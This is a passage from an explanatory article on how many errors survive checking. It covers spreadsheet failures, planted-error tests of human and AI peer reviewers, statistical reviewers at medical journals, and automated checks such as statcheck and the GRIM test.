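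A risk committee had approved the model, according to CFO, a magazine for finance executives. The magazine also relays the bank's findings that the investment office's risk committee met infrequently and that some risk managers did not feel independent enough to challenge the office. A US Senate subcommittee was harsher. In a passage quoted in *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*, on the investor website Insider Monkey, the senators describe a model with "flawed and untested components" that depended on someone uploading trading data by hand every day. The man who had developed the model also operated it, worked for the traders whose risk it measured, and had never built such a model before, none of which broke the bank's rules. Committee approval under these conditions was a much weaker check than having an independent person work through the formulas.

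The losses prompted scrutiny that had been missing from the approval. The bank disclosed about $2 billion in losses on 10 May 2012. In the quarterly report it filed that day, management still judged the bank's disclosure controls to be effective, according to an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The bank's 129-page report followed in January 2013.

Traders chose the position that lost $6 billion, and the report attributed only part of the blame to the spreadsheet error. A correct figure might have led the bank to reduce its risk sooner, but the size of the loss doesn't show how much sooner.

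### Covid-19 cases that ran out of rows

In autumn 2020 the official count of Covid-19 cases in England left out thousands of positive tests because officials had transferred laboratory results through an old Excel file format that holds at most 65,536 rows per sheet. The omission also delayed contact tracing, which involves finding and warning people who had been near an infected person.

This error differs from the other two because every row in the file could be correct. A check of each cell against the laboratory's records could have found nothing wrong, because the problem was missing rows. Laboratory inspectors also tend to miss omissions like this. The simplest protection is to compare the number of records sent with the number received, which takes seconds and requires no understanding of the contents. The same kind of comparison would have exposed the range error in the debt paper,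 where the text gave 96 country-years and the formula used 71.

### Why famous failures do not give an error rate

In all three cases the reported numbers looked reasonable. Nobody could tell from an average of −0.1%, a moderate risk figure or a daily case count that something was missing or halved. The errors were found only after something outside the spreadsheet, such as a student's figures that would not match or a portfolio that lost far more than expected, led somebody to check inside it. To find such errors before they do damage, reviewers need the file itself and an independent total to compare it with.

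These cases can't show how often serious spreadsheet errors survive review because, as with retraction notices, the public hears only about errors that somebody noticed and disclosed. Three known cases imply about 30 in all if one serious error in ten becomes public, and about 3,000 if one in a thousand does. The cases also don't show how many equally important spreadsheets were sound.

Whether an error becomes well known also depends on things other than the error itself. The range error moved Reinhart and Rogoff's average by about 0.3 percentage points, and in a paper that no politician had cited it would probably still be uncorrected. A student found it while working on a term paper, after Reinhart and Rogoff agreed to share their spreadsheet. To estimate an error rate, researchers have to select analyses before they know whether anything is wrong with them, as some re-checks of published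 research code have done.

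## Planted errors in manuscripts sent to journal reviewers

Reinhart and Rogoff's paper did not go through ordinary peer review, in which experts advise a journal's editor on whether to publish a manuscript. Medical journals have measured how many errors these reviewers find by sending them manuscripts with planted errors. The reviewers found roughly a quarter to a third of the serious errors, about half the rate for people who inspect spreadsheets.

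### The BMJ trial

The BMJ, a general medical journal, tested how many errors its reviewers found and whether training helped them find more. For *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) took three published reports of randomised trials, all comparing ways of organising clinical work, removed the authors' names, and inserted nine major and five minor errors in each. They randomly assigned about 600 reviewers to a one-day workshop, a self-taught package that came by post, or no training, and sent all of them the first paper before the training began. Not everyone returned a review. The second paper followed two to three months after the training, and the third about six months later.

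*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) gives the overall averages, which correspond to detection rates of 29%, 30% and 33%. The table combines these averages with the results for each group in the 2004 report.

| Major errors found, out of nine | First paper | Second paper | Third paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reviewers | 2.58 | 2.71 | 3.0 |
| No training | similar in all groups | 2.13 | 2.71 |
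| Workshop | similar in all groups | 2.96 | 3.18 |
| Self-taught package | similar in all groups | 3.14 | 3.37 |

Reviewers varied a good deal in how many errors they found. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on peer review and predatory publishers, gives a standard deviation of 1.9 errors for the first paper, and its figures imply that many reviewers found one error or none while others found five or more.

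The rise from 29% to 33% could have causes other than practice. Two of the three groups had received training by the second paper, and the third paper's errors may have been easier to find. The reviewers who dropped out after the first paper were also weaker, having found an average of 2.11 errors in it, compared with 2.67 for those who continued. All the reviewers were volunteers, and about half of those the journal considered did not take part, so the journal's reviewers in general may catch errors at a different rate.

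In all three papers, reviewers caught biased randomisation more often than any other error. This is a flawed way of assigning patients to treatments that can make the groups differ from the start. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection identified it, but fewer than 40% of the others did. If half of all reviewers caught it in the first paper, the average detection rate for the other eight major errors was 26%. Schroter and colleagues warn editors in particular about errors concerning a study's context.

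Contradictions between reported results may be even harder to notice. The NHS's *Effect of revealing authors conflicts of interests in peer review* summarises an editorial that cites a study in which 260 readers missed 95% of the 39 discrepancies in a clinical trial report. These discrepancies were not planted, and each was a pair of statements that could not both be true. To find one, a reader has to compare numbers in different parts of an article, but can spot biased randomisation in a single passage of the methods section.

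### How much training helped

On the second paper, the trained groups found about one more major error than the untrained group, a detection rate of about 34% compared with 24%. Editors also scored the quality of each review from 1 to 5. The self-taught group scored 0.29 points higher than the untrained group and the workshop group 0.16 points higher, but the researchers had decided in advance that a difference below 0.4 would not matter to an editor. Of the workshop attendees who answered the question, 81% had expected their reviews to improve.

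By the third paper, trained reviewers' lead over untrained ones had shrunk to about half an error. Schroter and colleagues found that this difference was no longer statistically significant after they adjusted for reviewers' first results and for the number of comparisons. But *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, a 2023 review by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, reports 3.25 errors found with training and 2.7 without, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of 0.20 to 0.90. Those figures match the third paper, so the benefit may have lasted, though Cochrane has little confidence in the estimate, which rests on one trial.

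The trained reviewers' advantage shrank between the second and third papers because the untrained reviewers' average rose by more than theirs did. Even if training accounted for the whole difference between the groups, reviewers who had taken the course still missed nearly two thirds of the major errors. Earlier observational research had linked better reviewing to extended training in epidemiology and statistics, which is closer to a specialist statistical reviewer's background than a one-day course could be.

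### Earlier tests and the effect of the result

The BMJ had already run a simpler experiment with a paper it was about to publish. Researchers inserted eight weaknesses and sent the paper to 420 potential reviewers, and 221 returned a report. These reviewers found two of the eight weaknesses on average. Nobody found more than five, and 16% found none. Hiding the authors' names from reviewers or making reviewers sign their reports made no difference to the number found. One group did not know they were taking part in a study, and performance did not differ significantly between the groups. Reviewers in the later trial knew that the papers were tests, but this result makes it less likely that their low detection rates came from a lack of effort on an artificial task.

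In a similar test, the *Annals of Emergency Medicine* sent an invented manuscript to 262 reviewers, and those who replied missed about two thirds of its major errors. Editors seem to have some idea of which reviewers are good at finding errors. Among 124 people who reviewed a fictitious manuscript, the number of flaws they reported correlated moderately (0.53) with editors' average rating of their reviews. An editor who chose reviewers by such ratings would still pick many who miss a lot.

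Detection also depends on what the paper concludes. Emerson, Warme and co-workers sent 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals one of two versions of a randomised trial. The versions differed only in whether the treatment appeared to work. According to the European Association of Science Editors' summary, *Positive-outcome bias in peer review*, reviewers reported more errors in the version that found no difference. They rated the methods higher in the positive version, although the methods sections were identical, and were more likely to recommend publishing it.

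The reviewers may have read the positive version less closely, or they may have noticed the same problems and thought them too minor to mention. Either way, the editor would receive fewer warnings about the version that claimed the treatment worked. A detection rate measured with a disappointing result may therefore overstate how often reviewers catch errors when they like the result.

### Whether reviewers stop once they have decided to reject

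All these experiments count the errors that reviewers write down, and a reviewer who has found a fatal flaw has little reason to list the rest. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford who reviewed the BMJ's paper with eight weaknesses, described doing this in a letter to *Times Higher Education*. She told the editors that the paper had a number of fatal flaws, listed three, and offered a fuller list, which they never requested. She suspects that many other reviewers did the same. She also argues that reviewing is a matter of interpretation and judgement, and that the BMJ treated it as a technical task of spotting errors.

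Schroter and colleagues accept that some reviewers may have stopped early. They point out that this should have affected all three groups equally, so the comparison between trained and untrained reviewers should still be valid. However, the detection rates would be too low if many reviewers had noticed errors that they didn't report.

Early stopping can't explain the results of reviewers who did not recommend rejection. If they wanted the authors to revise the paper, they had good reason to list the problems they saw, yet they reported fewer errors than those who rejected it. Early stopping also doesn't explain why 16% of reviewers in the earlier BMJ study reported none of the eight weaknesses, unless they rejected the paper for other reasons. If the three flaws Greenhalgh found were among the planted ones, she was above the average of two.

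These comparisons don't prove that the rejecting reviewers listed everything they noticed. People who notice more errors are more likely to reject a paper, so their lists could be longer than other people's and still incomplete. But they would have had to leave out many errors for the true detection rate to be 60%, as in the spreadsheet experiments. About two thirds of reviewers recommended rejecting the first paper in the later trial. If the remaining third listed everything they noticed, a rough calculation based on the 60% rate implies that the rejecting reviewers noticed at least 6.8 of the nine major errors on average, but wrote down fewer than four. Some surely left errors out, but it is hard to believe that they left out that many on average.

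Greenhalgh's objection is stronger when applied to the purpose of reviewing. An editor mainly needs to know whether to publish, and reviewers did better at that than at listing errors. On the second paper, untrained reviewers found only 24% of the major errors, but 76% of these reviewers recommended rejection, which Schroter and colleagues considered the right advice. Among reviewers with the self-taught package, 92% recommended rejection. The 24% is a detection rate, while the 76% and 92% are closer to d in the formula for the share of passed work that is still wrong.

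The rejection figures would probably be much lower for an ordinary manuscript. Each test paper contained nine major errors, so a reviewer had nine chances to find a reason to reject it, and the researchers say that the BMJ would not usually send papers this bad out for review. If a paper has one major error of average difficulty, about 29% of reviewers will find it, so three independent reviewers would have at most a 64% chance of finding it between them. If a reviewer finds several errors and asks for a revision, the revised paper may look thoroughly checked but still contain most of its errors.

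### AI systems and planted errors

Researchers have begun to test AI reviewers with planted errors. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted ten errors in each of ten psychology papers and gave the papers to language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and to two commercial reviewing tools, Refine.ink and Reviewer3. He drew the errors from a list of 62 categories, including faulty statistics, poor measures and unjustified claims about cause. Another language model then judged whether each system's comments matched the planted errors. The table gives some of the results, with the last column calculated from the other two.

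| System | Planted errors caught, out of 100 | Comments made | Comments per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 66 | 704 | 10.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 356 | 5.9 |
| Refine.ink | 57 | 305 | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, thinking | 52 | 227 | 4.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 | 4.8 |
| Reviewer3 | 30 | 125 | 4.2 |

Pooling every system's comments raised the total to 93. Running the same model three times found no additional errors, so the gain came from differences between systems. Even so, the systems tended to miss the same errors. If each of the 11 systems in Litvak's full results had had an independent chance of catching each error, they would almost certainly have caught all 100 between them.

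The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted something from a paper instead of altering it. In one case he removed the statements about preregistration (filing a study plan before seeing the data) and about having reported all measures and exclusions. Without those statements, a reader can't rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and reported only the ones that worked. The people who inspected spreadsheets also had trouble with omissions, probably because a reader has to know what should be there to notice that it is missing.

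The best AI system's 71% is not directly comparable with the 29% to 33% for the BMJ's reviewers, because no human reviewed Litvak's papers, no AI system reviewed the BMJ's, and the errors were different. The models found Litvak's first set of errors too easily, so he replaced it with subtler ones, many of which he made by deleting text. The 71% therefore depends partly on when he stopped making the test harder. He also checked only some of the errors and matches by hand, whereas two people independently scored every review in the BMJ trial.

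The missing count of false alarms is just as serious. GPT-5.5 with high reasoning made about 51 comments per paper, and nobody checked whether the comments that did not match a planted error were right. Some may have identified errors already in the original papers, and others may have been wrong. A system that makes more comments has more chances to match a planted error, and Litvak notes that the systems with longer lists generally caught more. If most of the other comments were false alarms, an author or editor would have to work through dozens to find the seven real errors.

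In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. They judged whether each criticism was correct, important and supported by enough evidence. GPT-5.2's criticisms met all three standards 60.0% of the time, compared with 48.2% for the highest-rated human reviewer of each paper.

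The AI systems made more incorrect criticisms than that human reviewer, but their correct ones were more often important and well supported. The comparison also favoured short lists. The researchers limited each AI system to five criticisms per paper, and the systems averaged 4.2, while human reviews averaged 8.8. If the highest-rated human wrote a review of average length, about 4.2 of its points would have been correct, important and well supported, compared with about 2.5 of GPT-5.2's. The study can't provide a detection rate for humans or AI, because nobody knows how many faults the papers contained.

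Kim and colleagues found that different AI systems raised the same issue in 21% of cases, compared with 3% for different human reviewers. A second AI reviewer would therefore probably add less than a second human, although Litvak gained a good deal by combining systems. About a quarter of the issues that AI systems raised were ones no human reviewer had mentioned. The systems also had weaknesses that the human reviewers did not. For example, they had a poor grasp of the conventions in specialised fields and tended to lose track of material spread across long papers and supplementary files. Kim and colleagues recommend using AI reviewers alongside human ones rather than in place of them.

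## What dedicated statistical reviewers add at medical journals

Some medical journals also send manuscripts to a statistical reviewer, someone trained in statistics who checks the methods and numbers. Altman (1998), in *Statistical Reviewing for Medical Journals*, argues that most medical analyses are done by people who don't understand statistics well enough, and that the ordinary reviewers who check them generally know no more. He lists 13 assessments of published papers, dating from 1966 to 1996, in which the share of papers with acceptable statistics ranged from 10% to 61%. He advises against averaging these results because the assessors defined errors differently.

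A statistical reviewer checks a study's design, analysis, presentation and conclusions. Some errors are hard to recognise without training. For example, researchers may analyse several measurements from each patient as if each came from a different person. Altman repeats another author's joke about a trial with this fault, which seemed to show that 22% of the patients but only 16% of the legs had died after a year. The mistake inflates the sample size and can make a chance result look significant.

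Checking the arithmetic reveals other errors. In one trial that Altman describes, two treatments stopped internal bleeding in 84% and 90% of patients. The authors gave a confidence interval of 0 to 19 percentage points for the difference, but an interval of this kind should be centred on the observed difference of six points, and the correct one was −7 to 19. They also concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although they had calculated that they needed 900 patients per group to detect a five-point difference and had settled for 100.

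Two journals recorded how statisticians judged manuscripts that other reviewers had already seen. Gardner, Altman and colleagues (1983), in *Is the statistical assessment of papers submitted to the "British Medical Journal" effective?*, followed 200 such papers. Statistical criticism contributed to the rejection of 73, and in 53 of those the statisticians had found serious problems. At *The Lancet*, Gore, Jones and Thompson (1992), in *The Lancet's statistical review process*, examined 191 papers that were still candidates for publication after ordinary review. The statistical reviewers recommended rejecting 14% and wanted substantial revision and another review for 32%. Some of their objections may have been to defensible choices, but probably not most.

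### How many journals use them

For *How often do leading biomedical journals use statistical experts* (2020), Hardwicke and Goodman surveyed 364 journals in 2017 and received 107 usable replies, mostly from editors-in-chief. Of these journals, 23% sent every research article to a statistical reviewer, while 34% did so for 10% of their articles or fewer. In a similar survey in the 1990s, about a third of journals statistically reviewed every article. The apparent fall could be due to chance, but there is no sign of an increase.

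The figures for medical journals in general are probably lower, because editors who value statistical review may have been more likely to reply, and the survey concentrated on leading journals, which can better afford it. About half of the journals that regularly used statistical reviewers paid them. Hardwicke and Goodman also cite a survey of 30 dermatology editors, 24 of whom rarely used statistical review.

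Journals that use statistical reviewers selectively have to decide which papers need one. *BMC Medicine* asks its ordinary reviewers whether they can assess the statistics. *How to spot a statistical problem*, an article in that journal, says this relies heavily on the statistical knowledge of people who may have no formal training. They can spot the worst errors but are likely to miss subtler ones, and may not realise they need help. *Annals of Emergency Medicine* is stricter. Under guidance from the American College of Emergency Physicians, the journal's editors can't let original research proceed without a review of its methods and statistics.

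### The Medicina Clínica trials

Two randomised trials at *Medicina Clínica*, a Spanish journal of internal medicine, tested whether adding a statistical reviewer improves manuscripts. *Effect of statistical review on manuscript quality in Medicina Clínica (Barcelona)* (Arnau, Cobo and colleagues, 2003) reported the first, which compared clinical reviewers alone with clinical reviewers plus a statistical one. Two evaluators, who did not know which manuscripts had received the extra review, scored how much 43 manuscripts improved between submission and publication. The statistical reviewer added 1.35 points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.45 to 3.16, so there may have been no effect.

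Some manuscripts in the clinical group went to statistical experts anyway, which would have hidden part of any benefit. An analysis that took this into account gave an interval of 0.3 to 3.7. This analysis is weaker evidence than the randomised comparison because the manuscripts that went to an expert may have differed from the others.

Cobo, Selva-O'Callagham and colleagues (2007) ran a larger randomised trial of 129 manuscripts, reported in *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles*. Every manuscript went to two clinical reviewers, and about half also went to one of 39 statistical reviewers, most of whom had degrees in statistics or medicine. Separately, the journal sent the clinical reviewers of about half the manuscripts a reporting checklist and suggested that they use it. Two evaluators scored each manuscript before and after review on 36 items, each worth 1 to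 5 points, for a total of 36 to 180.

The main analysis covered 115 manuscripts, which began with an average score of 84.5. Those without a statistical reviewer gained about 4.6 points and those with one gained about 10, a difference of 5.5. Even with the extra reviewer, the average final score was only about 95, below the scale's midpoint of 108. The suggestion to use a checklist added 0.9 points, which could easily be due to chance.

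The published 95% confidence interval for the effect of the statistical reviewer, 4.3 to 6.7, looks too narrow. Cobo and colleagues report that the improvements had a standard deviation of 6.4 points. There were 55 manuscripts with a statistical reviewer and 60 without, so the standard error of the difference should be

6.4 × √(1/55 + 1/60) ≈ 1.2

A 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way, which here would give 3.2 to 7.8. The published interval extends only 1.2 points each way, or one standard error. A secondary analysis in the same paper has an interval of 3.4 to 8.5, which is close to the expected width. If the main interval is a mistake, the effect is less certain than the paper suggests but still clearly above zero.

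Statistical expertise may not have caused the improvement. The manuscripts with a statistical reviewer had three reviewers and the others had two, and Cobo and colleagues accept that any extra reviewer might have helped. The description of quantitative methods improved most, which suggests that expertise mattered, but scores for organisation and style rose too. A trial that gave the other manuscripts a third clinical reviewer could have distinguished between the two explanations.

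The meta-analysis *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* combines the two trials, leaving out the manuscripts in the checklist groups. Across the remaining 105 manuscripts, adding a statistical reviewer raised quality by 0.58 standard deviations, with a 95% interval of 0.19 to 0.98. If improvements follow a bell curve, then about 66% of the time a manuscript with a statistical reviewer would improve more than one without. Both trials came from one research team at one journal, so the effect could differ elsewhere.

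### Why a quality score is not a detection rate

Nobody counted the errors in these manuscripts, so the trials can't show what share of errors reviewers caught. The evaluators scored how well each manuscript reported its research. Authors can gain points by describing their sample more fully or adding confidence intervals, even if the original analysis had no errors. In Cobo and colleagues' trial, having a statistical reviewer raised the score for study design by 0.41 points. A reviewer can't change the design of a finished study, so the authors had presumably described it better.

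A serious correction, though, may barely affect the score. If a reviewer notices that an analyst swapped the labels of the treated and untreated patients, the correction reverses the paper's conclusion, but the manuscript may have been just as clear and complete before. And if the authors ignore a reviewer's comment about an error, the comment doesn't raise the score. An increase of 5.5 points therefore can't be converted into a number of errors found.

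### Papers before and after statistical review

Other researchers have counted the statistically acceptable papers before and after review, which is easier to interpret. Gardner and Bond examined 45 papers that the BMJ published in the first half of 1988. According to Smith (1990), in *Journalology*, five were acceptable at submission and 38 at publication. Altman adds that in four of the seven papers that were still unacceptable, the statistical reviewer's criticisms had not been dealt with adequately.

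Statistical reviewers found problems in at least 37 of the 40 papers that needed work, assuming that the five acceptable papers stayed acceptable and that the reviewers prompted the improvement in the other 33. This is far better than the detection rates for ordinary reviewers, but it counts papers, not single errors. Gardner and Bond also judged the papers with the checklists that the BMJ used in its statistical assessments, so they could easily have overlooked the same problems as the reviewers. Their sample included only papers that the BMJ later published, and they had no comparison group to show how much ordinary reviewers and editors would have improved them.

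In an older study, Schor and Karten judged 28% of 149 papers in ten medical journals statistically acceptable. After the *Journal of the American Medical Association* introduced statistical review, they repeated the assessment on a smaller sample and found 74% acceptable. The two samples contained different papers, so something other than the reviewers may have contributed to the change.

Hardwicke and Goodman describe a study by Schriger and co-workers at a leading emergency medicine journal, where many errors that statistical reviewers had flagged remained in the published articles. Some authors claimed to have made corrections that they had not made, while others ignored the comments or argued against them, and no editor followed up. Some comments never reached the authors. In the 2017 survey, 72% of the journals that regularly used statistical reviewers always or usually showed them the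 revised manuscript, which should help them catch some of these failures.

### Early-career reviewers with a checklist

Some checks don't require a statistician. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* (2019), Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues tested whether beginners could find missing information in reports of randomised trials. They selected 120 reports from 24 medical journals, lost one to a technical fault, and obtained the originally submitted manuscripts. Each of the remaining 119 went to a different early-career researcher who had never reviewed a trial report.

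These researchers took an online training course and then used a checklist tool to assess nine items. Eight were about whether the manuscript gave essential information, such as how the authors had randomised patients and what harms occurred. The ninth was whether the authors had changed the trial's primary outcome, the main result they had said in advance they would measure. Pairs of experienced reviewers of medical evidence decided the correct answers. Chauvin and colleagues then checked which of these problems the journals' own reviewers had raised.

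They report *sensitivity*, the share of inadequate items that the reviewer flags, and *specificity*, the share of adequate items that the reviewer does not flag. Adequate items that the reviewer flags are false alarms.

| | Early-career researcher with the tool | Usual peer review |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete reporting: sensitivity | 86% | 20% |
| Incomplete reporting: specificity | 61% | 77% |
| Changed primary outcome: sensitivity | 61% | 11% |
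| Changed primary outcome: specificity | 77% | 98% |

Across all nine items, the early-career researchers in the tool group found 352 of the 421 problems and raised 241 false alarms. The usual reviewers found 80 problems and raised 131 false alarms. The tool group found 272 more problems but also raised 110 more false alarms.

Reviewers can find more problems just by flagging more items, so it also matters how often their flags are right. Since 39% of all the items were inadequate, flags placed at random would be right about 39% of the time. The usual reviewers' flags were right 38% of the time, so they did no better than chance on these items. The early-career researchers' flags were right 59% of the time, which shows that they did more than flag more items.

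The results differed greatly between items. For trial registration, the early-career researchers found 89% of problems and wrongly flagged only 5% of adequate manuscripts. For harms reporting, they found 97% of problems but also flagged 92% of adequate manuscripts, so their flags were almost useless to an editor. False alarms also make up a larger share of flags when problems are rare. If 10% of items were inadequate, only about one flag in five would be right at the same overall sensitivity and specificity.

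Some of the false alarms may have come from the tool's stricter standard. The tool marked an item incomplete if any required detail was missing, while the experts were told to object only if the gap would seriously hinder someone combining evidence from several trials. When the experts rechecked all 372 false alarms from both groups, without knowing which group had raised them, they changed their minds about only eight.

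The comparison also puts the usual reviewers at a disadvantage, because nobody had asked them to check these nine items, and Chauvin and colleagues counted an item as passed if no reviewer mentioned it. The 20% is how often ordinary reviews mention missing information, not how often reviewers would notice it if they looked. However, each manuscript had an average of 2.5 usual reviewers, compared with one early-career researcher.

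A checklist should be especially useful for catching omissions. It may have worked better here than at *Medicina Clínica* because the tool required an answer on every point, while the Spanish reviewers could ignore their checklist. The early-career researchers also had training and no other task, so we can't tell from the study how much of the improvement came from the tool.

### Without the data and code

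A complete report can still contain a wrong analysis. Altman warned that the growing use of complex methods, such as multiple regression, had created new problems, many of which "cannot be detected in published papers". Suppose an analyst accidentally drops 300 people while combining two patient files. If the analyst then calculates every table from the combined file, all the totals will agree, and a statistician who sees only the manuscript will have no reason to suspect an error.

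Altman treats careless presentation, such as tables that don't add up or results with far too many decimal places, as a sign that there may be worse errors elsewhere. He mentions a paper that compared patients before an operation and two years afterwards, and reported a highly significant increase in their age. But a tidy manuscript doesn't show that the code behind it is correct. A reviewer can ask the authors to repeat an analysis, but without the data and code, the reviewer has to trust their answer. Reinhart and Rogoff's range error, for instance, was visible only in the spreadsheet.

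## Statistical reporting errors that remain in published articles

Readers can find some errors from the published article alone because its numbers are inconsistent with each other. Researchers have written software that checks thousands of articles for such inconsistencies. In large scans of psychology and linguistics journals, it flagged at least one in about half of the articles it could check.

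### Recalculating p-values with statcheck

The largest scans check *p-values*. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect, and researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below .05. Psychologists usually report the p-value with a test statistic, which measures how far the result is from what would be expected if there were no effect, and the degrees of freedom, which depend mainly on the sample size. Anyone can recalculate the p-value from these two numbers.

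A free program called statcheck automatically checks articles for misreported p-values, as Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues explain in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)* (2015). It converts an article to plain text and searches for results in American Psychological Association (APA) format, which gives the test statistic, degrees of freedom and p-value in a fixed order. It recalculates each p-value from the other values and flags the result if the printed p-value differs. It adds a stronger flag if the two p-values fall on opposite sides of .05, because the mismatch then changes whether the result counts as significant.

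Suppose an article contains "t(28) = 1.90, p < .05". A t of 1.90 with 28 degrees of freedom gives a p-value of about .07. The article calls the result significant, but the correct p-value is above .05, so the error gets the stronger flag.

The program allows for rounding before it flags an error. A printed value of 2.0 could be anything from 1.95 to 2.05, and with 28 degrees of freedom the p-value could then be as low as .0498. So "t(28) = 2.0, p < .05" passes, although exactly 2.0 would give .055. Rounding can't explain the first example, since even 1.905 gives .067.

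The program also allows for one-sided tests, which look for an effect in only one direction and halve the p-value when the effect goes the predicted way. Halving the p-value of .07 in the first example would make the result significant. If the words "one-tailed", "one-sided" or "directional" appear anywhere in the article, statcheck accepts a result that would be correct as a one-sided test. This can hide errors, because a single mention of a directional hypothesis in the introduction can make statcheck accept a mistake in a two-sided test elsewhere in the article.

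### Impossible averages and the GRIM test

The GRIM test (short for "granularity-related inconsistency of means") checks averages of whole-number answers, such as ratings from 1 to 7. For example, if an article reports that 20 people gave an average rating of 3.47, their ratings must add up to a whole number. A total of 69 gives an average of 3.45 and 70 gives 3.50, so 3.47 is impossible.

The average may still be correct. If one of the 20 people skipped the question, 19 ratings totaling 66 would give 3.47, and the only error would be the failure to report the missing answer.

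The test works best on small samples. With 20 answers, only 20 of every 100 two-decimal averages are possible, so the test would catch about 80% of averages with random wrong digits. It would catch about half with 50 answers and none with 100 or more, because every two-decimal average is possible at that size.

*The GRIM Test* introduced a method for detecting impossible averages and applied it to 260 recent articles in leading psychology journals. Of the 71 articles suitable for testing, 36 contained at least one impossible average and 16 contained several. The result may not hold for the other 189, since studies with small samples are easier to test and could also be less carefully done.

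### How common the mismatches are

Nuijten and colleagues ran statcheck, a program that recalculates p-values from the reported test results, on 30,717 articles from eight psychology journals. It extracted 258,105 p-values from 16,695 of them. Of those 16,695 articles, 49.6% had at least one p-value that didn't match the recalculated one, and 12.9% had at least one mismatch that changed whether a result was significant. Of the individual p-values, 9.7% didn't match, and 1.4% had a mismatch that changed significance.

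The mismatches probably cluster in some articles. In the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, the median article had 19 results, and on average 9.0% of an article's p-values were mismatched. If each result had an independent 9% chance of a mismatch, an article with 19 results would have an 83% chance of containing at least one mismatch, but only 57.6% of the journal's articles contained one. Some authors presumably repeat the same mistake. For example, statcheck counts "p = .000" as an error because a p-value can't be exactly zero, and an author who copies it from a computer printout is likely to do so repeatedly.

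Five of the journals supplied articles for the whole period from 1985 to 2013, and the share of mismatched p-values in them stayed level or fell. In two of the five, the share of articles with at least one mismatch still rose because authors were reporting more tests per article. Mismatches that changed whether a result was statistically significant became slightly less common.

The errors also tended to favour the authors. Among p-values reported as significant, 1.56% should not have been, while 0.97% of those reported as non-significant should have been significant. Some researchers may round .054 down to .05 on purpose; about one in five psychologists admitted doing so in a survey that Nuijten and colleagues cite. Others may not double-check a result they hoped for. Or authors may make both kinds of mistake equally often, with journals more likely to publish the ones that produce a significant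 result. In that case, peer review would add to the errors in print as well as fail to remove them.

The effect on the literature as a whole was small. Authors reported 76.6% of the p-values as significant, and 74.4% were significant after recalculation.

In *Statistical reporting inconsistencies in experimental linguistics*, Etemady and Roettger (2025) found almost the same rates in 13 linguistics journals. The table compares the two scans with an older study of medical articles, which Nuijten and colleagues summarise.

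| | Psychology, 1985–2013 | Linguistics, 2000–2023 | Medicine, published 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles with usable results | 16,695 | 6,268 | 44 |
| P-values checked | 258,105 | 82,991 | 244 |
| P-values with a mismatch | 9.7% | 12.6% | 11.5% |
| P-values with a mismatch that changes significance | 1.4% | 1.5% | 0.4% |
| Articles with any mismatch | 49.6% | 49% | 31.5% |
| Articles with a mismatch that changes significance | 12.9% | 12% | not given |

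Etemady and Roettger also cite scans of fields such as cyber security and experimental philosophy. Across the earlier studies, between 10% and 63% of articles had a mismatch. The 10% figure comes from two psychiatry journals and looks doubtful. In Nuijten and colleagues' summary of that study, 14.3% of 5,464 results were wrong but only 10.1% of 345 articles contained an error. That would mean an average of about 22 errors per faulty article, even though the average article had only 16 results.

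All these figures could be too low for less prestigious journals. In *The (mis)reporting of statistical results in psychology journals* (2011), Bakker and Wicherts sampled 281 articles from both high- and low-impact psychology journals and judged about 18% of the statistical results to be incorrectly reported.

A mismatch that changes significance may still be harmless if the authors mistyped a number but interpreted the result correctly. Etemady and Roettger read the relevant passages in 164 articles with such a mismatch, and could tell in 155 how the authors had interpreted the result. In 132 of those (85%), the authors' conclusion matched the printed p-value rather than the recalculated one. Some of these conclusions may still be right, because the printed p-value could be correct and the test statistic mistyped.

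### The dispute over statcheck's accuracy

Thomas Schmidt, a psychologist at the University of Kaiserslautern, began to criticise statcheck after its developers' project scanned two of his articles and posted the results publicly. In *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm* (Schmidt, 2016), he objects mainly that the program can't handle corrected p-values. Researchers often raise a p-value to compensate for running many tests, or for data that don't meet a test's assumptions. With some corrections, they customarily report the original test statistic and degrees of freedom beside the corrected p-value. Statcheck then flags a mismatch even though the researchers have done nothing wrong. It also fails to flag results when researchers forget a correction they should have made.

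In Schmidt's first article, statcheck read 86 of 98 tests and flagged 18, of which four were real mistakes and 14 were false alarms. In the second, it read 51 of 82 tests and flagged 17, of which one was a real mistake and 16 were false alarms. Across both articles, only five of the 35 flags were correct.

The program gave its stronger flag to one of the four real mistakes in the first article, where the printed p-value was .035 and the recalculated one was .094. But the mistake was a typo in one of the other numbers, and the result was significant after all. The program can detect that three numbers disagree but not which of them is wrong.

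Two articles that used the same correction throughout can't show how often statcheck raises false alarms in general. Nuijten and colleagues had argued that corrections were too rare to matter, since only 0.3% of the articles in their sample contained the word "Bonferroni", a common correction. Schmidt found the word in 7.6% of the roughly 800 papers in his collection. His collection wasn't a random sample, but 0.3% seems low for articles with a median of 11 tests each.

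The hand check in Nuijten and colleagues' paper is a better guide. Jelte Wicherts, a co-author of the paper, and two other researchers had earlier checked 49 articles by hand and found mismatches in 49 of 1,148 results, or 4.3%. Statcheck read 775 of the same results and flagged 56, or 7.2%. Eleven of those flags, about a fifth, were false alarms caused by corrected p-values. Another 11 were for "p = .000", which breaks reporting rules but rarely misleads anyone, and which the hand checkers had accepted. Without these 22 flags, statcheck's rate falls to 34 of 775, or 4.4%, almost the same as the hand checkers'.

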